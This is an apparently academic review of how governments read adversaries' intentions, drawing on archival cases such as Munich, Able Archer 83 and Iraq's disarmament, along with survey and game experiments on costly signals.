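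In Britain, Sir Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Vansittart's evidence included Hitler's writings and daily German speeches and broadcasts. In 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, took this as proof that Germany could not be trusted to keep treaties. Neville Chamberlain still believed that Hitler's aims were limited, even after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. He gave up that belief only in March 1939, when German troops occupied what was left of the Czech lands.

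Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, relied on a single index to judge whether Germany would turn on Britain. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the 1935 agreement that limited its navy. Although a breach would have been good evidence of hostility, Germany's compliance was poor evidence of peaceful aims, because a government that wanted to lull Henderson could keep the agreement while it expanded on land.

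The British military chiefs estimated the danger of war from the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready before January 1942. This evidence is weaker than the American evidence, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the chiefs may have written about weapons because they had been asked about them.

Civilian leaders did not treat the adversary's armaments as their main evidence about its long-term intentions in any of the three cases. That finding may not hold everywhere. For *Identifying intentions*, Rostoks (2017) interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers, who regarded Russia's military capabilities as crucial for judging its intentions. They also cited its domestic politics and its breaches of international norms. A small country has more reason to watch the army of a much larger neighbour. But these are self-reports,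 and Latvia neglected its defence spending for years after joining NATO in 2004, while Russia was modernising its forces.

### What officials cite and what moves them

The same caution applies, less strongly, to documents. Process tracing recovers the reasons officials wrote down, which may not be the reasons they acted on. A president who trusts Gorbachev because he likes him would still do better to cite Afghanistan when defending his policy to Congress. Private papers, such as Chamberlain's letters to his sister, are more revealing than speeches because the writer had less to gain from them. Historians who prefer such papers are reasoning like an intelligence service that prefers an intercepted letter to a press release.

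Yarhi-Milo does not assess whether the observers were right, which would have required her to first establish what the German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be at the time. Later events showed that Chamberlain was wrong, but they did not show whether Carter or Vance was right. Vance thought that the Soviet Union had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan, and he may have been correct. A study of this kind can show that one official dismissed a costly action and another did not, but not which of them weighed it properly.

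The selective attention thesis is also hard to refute, because expectations, a personal theory or vividness can explain almost any reaction by a leader. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that the thesis cannot predict when a given leader will change course. It does predict which of two leaders is more likely to accept reassurance, as well as the split between leaders and intelligence services, which appeared in all three cases. All the observers were Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries, because the adversaries' records were not good enough for a comparable study.

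### Personal impressions as evidence

Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their own impressions of a counterpart as credible evidence of sincerity. These impressions work as indices. A leader who studies the counterpart's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood is looking for what Goffman called expression given off.

Reagan held four summits with Gorbachev and wrote of "a chemistry" that came close to friendship. Other officials deferred to knowledge gained by meeting a leader in person. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled keeping in mind during briefings that Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not. If they disagreed about what Brezhnev would do next, Turner thought he had to allow that Carter might understand the man better.

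Chamberlain's dealings with Hitler show the danger of trusting a personal impression. The two men met three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that, despite the "hardness & ruthlessness" he thought he saw in Hitler's face, he had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler and was satisfied that Hitler would keep his promises. Some ministers were sceptical because Hitler had broken earlier promises, and he broke his word again six months later.

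Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that scholars have been wrong to dismiss face-to-face meetings as cheap talk. According to Holmes, the brain has dedicated processes for reading intentions from the cues people give in person. In his view, these processes let leaders judge intentions with more certainty than models of bargaining predict, and make cooperation more likely, even when each side has strong reasons to distrust the other.

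The Munich case fits much of this argument, since Chamberlain became more certain and cooperation followed. But he did not become more accurate. He noticed the ruthlessness in Hitler's face, an accurate cue, and then set it aside in favour of a more welcome impression. Holmes draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. These cells might help a person see that a man reaching for a glass means to drink from it, but judging whether he will keep a treaty months later is much harder.

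One disastrous error cannot refute a claim about what usually happens, and the archives record meetings with varied results. Lord Halifax, who became foreign secretary in 1938, spent three hours with Hitler in November 1937 and concluded that Germany had "no policy of immediate adventure". Germany annexed Austria four months later. Carter's rapport with Brezhnev came before the invasion of Afghanistan, but Brezhnev may have been sincere in June, since he had not yet decided to invade. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev turned out well. Meetings do not always produce trust, either. Hall and Yarhi-Milo cite the 1961 Vienna meeting between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, where personal impressions led to a negative judgment.

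A proper test of Holmes's argument would compare how often leaders leave a meeting trusting a counterpart who deserves it with how often they trust one who does not. These cases are too few and too famous to provide those rates. They do show that a leader's confidence after a meeting is a poor guide to whether he has judged correctly. In 1938, the ministers who relied on Hitler's record of broken promises judged him better than Chamberlain, who had met him in person.

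### A leader's past

Statistical studies cover many more cases but lose most of the detail. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, examined countries that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. The same plants can serve power stations or bombs, so other governments have to guess what they are for. Fuhrmann asked whether those governments judge intentions by costly signals or by who the leader is.

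He identified three costly signals. A state might publicly declare that it would build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or attack. It might ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exposes its plants to inspection. Or it might invest heavily in nuclear power, which makes little sense merely as cover for a bomb. His only measure of a leader's background was whether he or she had once taken part in a rebellion against the government. Former rebels have a reputation for taking risks and ignoring rules, so other states might expect them to want the bomb.

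Fuhrmann had no direct record of what governments believed, so he counted the military disputes, including threats and shows of force, that neighbours and major powers started with each nuclear-capable state from 1945 to 2000. In the raw figures, all four factors were related to disputes in the expected direction. States that had ratified the treaty, for example, were about 40% less likely to be targets. Once he controlled for military power, distance, trade, democracy, earlier disputes and other influences, none of the three costly signals had a statistically significant effect. A leader's past as a rebel still did, raising the chance of being targeted in a given year by 67%.

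A rebel past is an index in Spence's sense as well as Jervis's, because the leader can no longer change it. If governments do judge leaders by it, a former rebel who wants only electricity may be unable to convince them of that by signing any treaty.

But the result has other possible explanations. Research that Fuhrmann cites finds that former rebels are more aggressive in office, so other states may have been reacting to what these leaders did. He controlled for disputes that the target had started in the previous five years, but this deals with only part of the problem. Other governments may also have believed the costly signals and started disputes over something else. Among established rivals, the effect of a rebel past was much smaller and no longer significant. Fuhrmann suggests that rivalry may obscure what people would otherwise infer from a leader's biography. The costly signals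 had no significant effect among rivals either.

### Threats and actions in the Berlin crisis

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied what made the White House believe that the Soviet Union was willing to use force during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin and East Germany built the Wall. They also worked from archival documents, but did most of the reading by computer.

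The researchers collected more than 18,000 declassified documents. These included State Department telegrams reporting what Soviet officials said in private, transcripts of their public statements from a CIA service that monitored foreign broadcasts and press releases, and White House papers showing how American leaders judged the threat. The researchers also searched newspaper reports for Soviet and East German actions and found 91 hostile events, 81 of which were delays or detentions of military convoys and transports.

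They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and coded some 1,900 of these by hand for expressed or perceived willingness to use force. They then trained a statistical model on the words in the coded passages and used it to classify the rest. Finally, they compared the number of threats and hostile actions each week with the number of White House documents that expressed concern.

In a preprint of the paper, Katagiri and Min estimate how much one additional signal raised the weekly number of White House documents expressing worry. The table shows their results for statements by senior Soviet officials, with the range across two versions of the model.

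| Additional signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
|---|---|---|
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |

Actions had the largest effect, as one would expect. Private threats had more effect than public ones, even though the theory of tied hands predicts the opposite. The estimated effect of public threats is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

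Katagiri and Min attribute this to noise. Public statements have to serve several audiences, so they are numerous, mixed and hard to interpret. Soviet public statements did vary more in their level of threat than private ones, but part of this difference may come from the sources. American diplomats chose what was worth reporting in a telegram, whereas the monitoring service tried to record everything.

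The method also has trouble separating belief from attention. A word-counting model gives similar results for a White House paper that passes on Khrushchev's threat to go to war whether its author believed the threat or was only reporting it. The study also infers influence from timing, but a private warning and a worried memo in the same week may both have been responses to a third event. Finally, the study measured only threats. Private promises of goodwill may not also do better than public ones, since Yoder argues that reassurance works differently.

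When a leader speaks privately, the listener need not suspect that he is playing to another audience, but he may still be lying to the listener. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately assured Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz trusted him, and the withdrawal began the following spring. Hitler also gave Chamberlain private assurances, but they proved false.

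Even an expensive public action can fail to convey its message if the target thinks it was meant for another audience. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces around the world on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders. Katagiri and Min recount that many concluded President Nixon had ordered it to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, while others did not realise how serious it was. The two governments resolved the standoff through private messages.

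## Histories of faked evidence and of openness that was not believed

Soviet troops were in fact leaving Afghanistan in 1988, however officials in Washington interpreted the withdrawal. In other cases, the evidence was false, observers saw preparations for an attack that nobody was planning, or a country that had given up its weapons could not convince others that it had.

### A dead officer's letters

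In Operation Mincemeat, Ewen Montagu of British naval intelligence and his colleagues used a corpse carrying misleading letters to hide the Allies' plan to invade Sicily. They dressed the body of a homeless Welshman, who had died from eating rat poison, in the uniform of a British marine officer and sent it to Spain by submarine. It was found in the sea off Huelva, in southern Spain, in April 1943. Andrews (2013) recounts that its papers named a fictitious Major William Martin and that it had an attaché case chained to its wrist. Letters in the case implied that the Allies would next land in Greece and Sardinia and would only pretend to threaten Sicily.

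The planners started from the checks the Germans might make, which Goffman called uncovering moves. They considered dropping the body by parachute, but *Operation Mincemeat* (Zabecki, 2023) explains that even a cursory autopsy would have shown that the man had died long before he hit the ground. A body in the sea could plausibly have been dead for days. It was also more believable that a courier would carry secret letters over water than over enemy territory. The planners chose Spain because German military intelligence, the Abwehr, had an efficient network there and would probably see the letters.

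They then filled the major's pockets. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* lists letters from his father and his fiancée, ticket stubs from a play on the night before he left London, and bills from an impatient tailor. These items, unrelated to the invasion, made Martin look like a real and slightly careless man, and the ticket stubs implied that he had been alive only days earlier. The British also made conspicuous efforts to get the case back, and the Germans heard about them. These efforts were a manipulated index, since a government that had really lost such letters would have behaved the same way.

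In Berlin, Alexis von Roenne, who headed the army's intelligence branch for the western enemies, had to judge whether the letters were genuine. Far Outliers (2026) reproduces an account of how little the Germans checked them. His analysts normally distrusted uncorroborated Abwehr reports because they thought the organisation inefficient and corrupt, but this time he had only a second-hand report from the Abwehr in Madrid. No German had examined the body, and the Germans had held the original letters for one hour, too short for forensic tests. Von Roenne nonetheless declared the letters genuine beyond question.

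The letters, the personal papers and the British anxiety were consistent because the same few people had produced them all. The tailor's bills could not show whether the courier was real, since a competent forger would have included them too. Tests of the dead man's organs, and perhaps of the paper and ink, could have shown this, but the Germans did none. The story also suited Hitler, who already worried about an Allied landing in the Balkans. The historian Ben Macintyre has suggested instead that the plan succeeded because von Roenne, the analyst who had to judge the letters, secretly opposed Hitler and vouched for them without believing them.

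The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943. The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler* credits Operation Mincemeat with drawing several German units away from the island, although other British deceptions pointed to the same false targets and probably contributed.

A fixed rule of dismissing secret papers that washed up on a beach would have given von Roenne the right answer in 1943, but it would have led an analyst to discard the real Allied plan seven months earlier. In 1942 a courier carrying details of the coming Allied landings in North Africa died when a British seaplane crashed off Cadiz. Glass, in *Whose body?*, says that the Spanish returned his despatches unopened. According to The Past, the British did not know whether the Abwehr had seen them and had to assume the worst.

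### Warning by checklist

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme to detect a surprise nuclear attack by the West. Its name, RYaN, comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme using the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, which became the KGB's main partner. Both services most wanted an agent who could report an American decision to attack. They had none, so they relied on things people could see and count.

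The Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded how the KGB explained its system. The archive that published his note describes the indicators as "objective" and hard to manipulate, which comes close to Jervis's idea of an index. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) asked its readers to watch for signs such as these:

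- an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House
- officials suddenly leaving receptions, dinners and balls at the same time
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- blood donation drives that reach into suburbs and rural areas
- the closure of the largest museums
- the mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat.

Most of these indicators have some connection with war. A government expecting a nuclear exchange would hold late meetings and need blood, but late meetings might also be about the budget, and hospitals need blood in peacetime too. By 1986 the list had 292 entries, and the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. If each of those 226 had only a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about eleven would appear each week on average without any preparation for war.

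An analyst can't interpret eleven indicators without knowing how many would appear before a real attack. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would mean war. Some indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle, reflected the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. The two services had good agents at NATO headquarters and knew that NATO's crisis procedures existed to give warning of a Warsaw Pact attack, but they decided that the same procedures could also support a Western attack.

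The compilers also dismissed innocent explanations in advance. They noted that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work" and that troops might stand ready under the pretext of an exercise. An officer following this advice would count a closed museum as a warning even if he saw that the repairs were real.

According to Wolf, a KGB general named Lev Shapkin warned the Stasi in August 1984 not to be misled by the large number of indicators. He wanted to keep only those for steps an attacker could not skip. He also pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack need not trigger every indicator. That was true, but it also meant that a week with few indicators was not very reassuring.

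The reporting system added to the alarm. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that Soviet officers abroad had to send in alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports frightened Moscow, which asked for more. The monthly summaries continued until April 1989. One from September 1987, a report on indicators of a sudden nuclear attack, recorded the elimination of intermediate and tactical nuclear missiles.

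The United States also had a list. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe the 123 indicators that the National Indications Center used in the early 1960s to watch for an attack by the Soviet Union or its allies. In their experiment, five specialists scored 28 of these indicators from −2 to +2 against each of seven hypotheses, which ranged from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. This scoring improves on counting indicators because it shows whether each one favors one explanation over another. The specialists agreed closely on many indicators, but they could not reconcile all their differences even after explaining their reasons.

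The American list included both more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer propaganda, which the Soviets might use to lull the United States. Either could be informative at the right moment, but if an observer always counts both as warnings, nothing the other side says can reassure that observer.

Lists of indicators may have a better record than RYaN suggests. Grabo, who spent three decades in American warning intelligence, says in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that analysts using indicators correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's entry into the war, but hardly anyone believed them. She was defending her own profession, and a fair assessment would also count such analysts' false alarms.

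### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In its script, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to nuclear strikes on the East. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it used new message formats and sent messages that moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. A related exercise had just flown 16,000 American troops to Europe in radio silence. Several of these features matched entries in the RYaN catalogue. Relations were also unusually bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

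American officials knew that Moscow was nervous. Miles recounts in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that they kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistook the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 for preparations for a real attack. The claim that they did began with Gordievsky. He said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

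The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified records, describes a January 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. Perroots wrote that a Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He had advised against raising the American alert in response, and he later came to think that raising it could have been disastrous. The State Department published the memo in 2021 and has since deleted it from its official history.

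Perroots's memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) to investigate. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also described a KGB computer model that was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that it might have to strike first. In February 1984, a Soviet colonel wrote in the General Staff's confidential journal that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack.

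Miles replies with records from the Warsaw Pact countries. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the main decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Miles concludes that it was a research project that nobody would have relied on when deciding whether to start a war. East German officers knew the script of Able Archer in advance. Their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear release channels believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, spent its next two meetings mostly on domestic matters. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

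The timing of the Soviet alert is the strongest evidence that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons and could best have hidden a real attack. Leaders who feared one would hardly have relaxed then. Soviet generals later testified that nobody was frightened, but this is weaker evidence because they may have preferred to remember themselves as calm.

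Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, warns against using American archives to establish what foreign leaders believed. The PFIAB had good evidence of what American officials thought about Soviet fears, but much less about the fears themselves. On present evidence, Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack that week. There was still some danger, because an American counter-alert could have frightened commanders who had been calm.

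Miles attributes much of the Soviets' confidence to their monitoring of NATO's release channels. So as far as anyone can tell, information that NATO had not meant to provide reassured the Soviets more than the president's deliberate absence did.

Washington had to decide whether Soviet fear was a performance. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid or "fabricating the appearance of fear to intimidate and sway us" (from a record quoted in Miles (2021), *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). In McFarlane's account, Reagan thought he should ignore the apparent fear in either case. Yet Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. The following March he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the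 fear was real or propaganda.

The National Security Archive's answer of "both" is plausible. Soviet leaders stirred up public alarm to stop the new missiles, as Miles points out, but a government can exaggerate a fear it really has.

### Two countries that had disarmed

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. It did not tell the agency's inspectors that some of the material had come from bombs. De Klerk revealed this only in March 1993, when he invited the inspectors to examine the former weapons programme and visit any site they asked to see.

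The inspectors' main worry was that South Africa might have kept some highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in its bombs. They went through the enrichment plant's daily operating records, calculated how much it could have produced and compared the result with the declared stock. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors had to do much more work on the records to explain why. The IAEA reported in September 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made, and that it had found no sign of a continuing programme. Inspectors also watched South Africa disable its nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

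Iraq had also got rid of its weapons, but in a way that left it unable to prove it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. It then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, with no inspectors present and few usable records. Until 1995 it denied that it had ever made biological weapons. Inspectors left in 1998. When they returned in November 2002, Iraq let them into the sites they chose, and in December it handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages.

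Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq was cooperating rather well on access. But most of Iraq's weapons declaration repeated earlier documents, and it did not resolve old discrepancies. An Iraqi air force document suggested that about 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which he said had welcomed inspection as a way to create confidence. He thought Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

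The American and British governments went further and treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. They invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for them, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme.

| | South Africa, 1991–93 | Iraq, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
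| What it disclosed | Its nuclear material, and later the bomb programme | A long declaration, mostly repeating earlier ones |
| What outsiders could check | Sites, staff, uranium stocks and plant records | Sites and some staff, but few records of the destruction in 1991 |
| What history it brought | Long secrecy about the bombs | Use of chemical weapons and years of lying to inspectors |
| What it still hid | Bomb designs, which it had destroyed, and a chemical and biological programme | Designs for banned missiles and a hope of restarting weapons work |

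South Africa was far from completely open, but what it withheld had little bearing on whether any uranium was missing. Uranium also suits this kind of check because it lasts and inspectors can weigh it. If soldiers pour a nerve agent into a pit and keep no records, inspectors have very little to measure.

In his 2006 article *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, Jervis argued that analysts had plausibly inferred that Iraq had banned weapons, but held this view much too confidently. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and it was hard to see why a country with nothing to hide would endure sanctions and risk invasion. He thought better analysis would have made the analysts less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. He also criticised them for attributing searches that found nothing to Iraqi skill at concealment, without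 asking what they would expect to see if there were no weapons.

Each empty site should have made observers less sure that Iraq had weapons. Suppose that, if Iraq was hiding weapons, inspectors had a one-in-twenty chance of finding them at any suspected site. An observer who began 90% sure that Iraq had weapons should be 76% sure after twenty empty sites and 54% sure after forty. These figures hold only if each search is an independent test, which it is not if Iraq can learn of visits and move the weapons in time. But an observer who takes for granted that Iraq can always do this will stay at 90%, because he uses his suspicion twice, first to set his starting estimate and then to dismiss the searches.

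Observers misread even evidence that Iraq had neither staged nor meant them to see. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Security Council with an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. After a decade of Iraqi deceit, this sounded like a cover-up. Woods, Lacey and Murray, who later studied captured Iraqi records, argued in their 2006 article *Saddam's Delusions* that the officers had been trying to comply with the UN's demands.

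Saddam Hussein had a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he regarded Iran as his main enemy and did not want it to know how weak Iraq was. He could not have convinced Washington that Iraq had no such weapons without also convincing Tehran. In December 2002 he surprised some of his own generals by telling them that Iraq had none.

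### The cases that history leaves out

These cases are a selective sample. Mincemeat is famous because it worked and because the winning side could safely publish the story. Histories cannot include deceptions that nobody has detected, and they seldom cover analysts who correctly threw planted papers away. Iraq is famous because the observers were wrong and a war followed. In a related point, Miles says so few nuclear crises are known that a new account of just one can change the general picture.

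Famous cases cannot show how often observers make mistakes, because mistakes may be more likely to become known than correct judgments. Suppose historians know of ten occasions when governments wrongly dismissed honest openness and two when they rightly dismissed a sham. If half of all such mistakes become known but only one in a hundred correct dismissals does, the true totals are 20 mistakes and 200 correct dismissals.

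A single well-documented case can still refute a general rule. Operation Mincemeat shows that staged evidence can look accidental, and the nerve agent conversation shows that unstaged evidence can mislead. South Africa shows that inspectors can come to believe a deliberate display of openness, even from a government that had hidden its bombs for years.

South Africa and Iraq differed in their records, their past conduct and the kind of weapons involved, and the United States was far more hostile to Iraq, so comparing the two cases does not show which difference mattered most. Libya had a long history of deception when it renounced its weapons programmes in 2003, but it handed over equipment and documents, and other governments largely believed it. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, his successors found chemical weapons that he had never declared.

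## Experiments on people who judge costly, suspect or observed behaviour

Experimenters give comparable groups of people the same story with one detail changed, so that any difference in judgement beyond chance must come from that detail. Historians cannot do this. They cannot, for example, rerun the inspections in Iraq with complete records to see whether Washington would have been reassured. In some experiments, the experimenters also assign the actor's true type, which lets them check whether observers judged it correctly. The experiments are less realistic than historical cases, since the stakes are often less than a dollar and the countries are invented, with names like X and Z.

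### A game of threats

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) asked whether paying for a signal changes the behaviour of its receiver as well as its sender. Quek's earlier doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), describes the experiments in detail.

Two players want the same prize, and the sender threatens to fight unless the receiver stays out. Half of the senders are resolved and always fight if challenged, while the other half are bluffers who never do. Only the sender knows which type he is. He can make the threat for free or pay 2 points to make it, which he loses whatever happens. The receiver sees whether the sender paid and then decides whether to stay out or challenge. The table gives each player's points before subtracting anything the sender paid.

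| | Receiver stays out | Receiver challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved sender | Sender 10, receiver 6 | Sender 4, receiver 2 |
| Bluffer | Sender 3, receiver 6 | Sender 2, receiver 10 |

Scaring the receiver off gains a bluffer only 1 point and a resolved sender 6, so only a resolved sender can profit from paying 2 points to do it. The game therefore has a separating equilibrium, like the one in Spence's job-market model, in which every resolved sender pays, no bluffer does, and receivers stay out only when they see a paid threat.

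Quek ran the game once online with 339 American adults and three times in a laboratory with 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved senders who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Bluffers who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a paid threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

Resolved senders were much more likely to pay than bluffers, as the theory predicts, although at least half of the resolved senders kept their points. Online, receivers behaved almost the same whether or not the sender had paid. In the laboratory, they stayed out more often after a paid threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

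The payoffs show roughly how far the senders misjudged the receivers. A resolved sender who pays 2 points for a chance to gain 6 benefits on average only if paying makes the receiver more likely to stay out by at least 33 percentage points. The actual difference was 4 percentage points online and 15 in the laboratory, so on average the resolved senders who paid would have done better not to pay.

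Receivers lost points too. The threats that online receivers saw came from an earlier trial, in which nine of 15 resolved senders and three of 15 bluffers had paid. A paid threat was therefore 75% likely to come from a resolved sender. Challenging it would earn 4 points on average, while staying out would earn 6 for certain. A free threat was only 33% likely to come from a resolved sender, and challenging it would earn about 7.3 on average. Receivers did not know these proportions, but they knew the payoffs and could have worked out from them that a bluffer had no reason to pay.

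The receivers probably did not reason this way. Quek gave another group of online receivers no information about the senders' payoffs, so they could not have reasoned this way. In that group, 62% stayed out after a paid threat and 45% after a free one. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that receivers who could follow the theory's logic responded more to cost than those who couldn't.

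The students did find paid threats more believable when Quek asked them afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the chance that the sender was resolved at 3.8 after a paid threat and 2.7 after a free one. Online receivers gave both kinds about 3.0. A researcher who only asked the students for their opinions would have concluded that costly signals work, but the students' choices leave this in doubt.

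With only about 100 receiver decisions in each experiment, Quek could easily have missed a moderate effect. The online players also competed for a bonus of at most one dollar. Quek suggests that the receiver has the harder task, because the sender knows his own type while the receiver has to consider the possibility of deception. If that is right, a well-meaning actor can satisfy every condition in Spence's model and still pay for a signal that has no effect on the receiver.

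### What an actor has spent and what it stands to lose

In surveys for the same thesis, Quek found that people paid more attention to what a country would gain or lose by acting than to what it had already spent. American adults read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. About 210 people took part in each of three comparisons:

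- When mobilising its army had been very costly for X, the average rating was 5.00, compared with 5.23 when it had not been. The difference was not statistically significant.
- When fighting the war would be very costly for X, the rating was 4.48, compared with 5.25 when it would not be.
- When backing down from a public threat would be very costly for X, the rating was 5.12, compared with 4.20 when it would not be.

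These readers seem to have asked what X would want to do when the moment came, and the money X had spent on mobilising did not help them answer that.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a later study, tested a wider range of costs by adding two kinds to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are future payments the actor cannot avoid, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are ones the actor has already paid but can offset by doing what it threatened. For example, a government that has built bomb shelters has made a later war less costly for itself.

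The 1,707 American adults in this study each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated the credibility of X's threat from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: X has paid it and cannot recover it | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: X pays it only if it does not carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
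| Instalment: X will pay it over time whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid it and recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only a reducible cost made the threat more credible than a free one when the cost was 2. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and these respondents could see from the scale that X had spent little when it could have spent much more. At a cost of 10, sunk costs and tied hands both made the threat more credible than a free one. For instalment costs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

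The first column is a reason to be cautious about the rest. The cost was zero in all four versions, yet the threat's rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the whole effect of an extreme sunk cost, and because Quek assigned people to versions at random, the wording must account for most of it. Mentioning a penalty for backing down, even a penalty of zero, may have made X sound serious. Reducible costs also started from the lowest rating, and even with a reducible cost of 2, the threat was less credible than with a tied-hands cost of 0.

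All of these signals were threats. For reassurance, the closest equivalent of a reducible cost might be a large deposit that a government pays to a third party and gets back only if it keeps the peace. Quek did not test such a deposit, and it may not work, since Yoder argues that most costly signals work less well for reassurance.

### Legislators, hawks and doves

Policymakers might read signals more skilfully than online volunteers do. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and compared them with the public. Signals that sank costs and signals that tied hands each made a state look more resolved to both groups.

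The result for sunk costs seems to conflict with the result of Quek's game. One possible reason is that a sunk cost in a story about a crisis is usually a military move, such as mobilising troops. Mobilising uses up money, but it also prepares the state to fight, as Slantchev pointed out. The 2 points in Quek's game were simply lost. In Quek's survey, people found the threat about as credible when mobilisation was cheap as when it was expensive, so they may have been reacting to the mobilisation itself rather than its cost.

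Legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the same signal. These differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. This fits the archival evidence that Reagan's advisers, all of them experienced, disagreed about Gorbachev. But researchers cannot assign people an outlook at random, so something correlated with outlook could explain part of the pattern. The experiment also concerned resolve, which is not what an observer wants to know about a state that offers peace.

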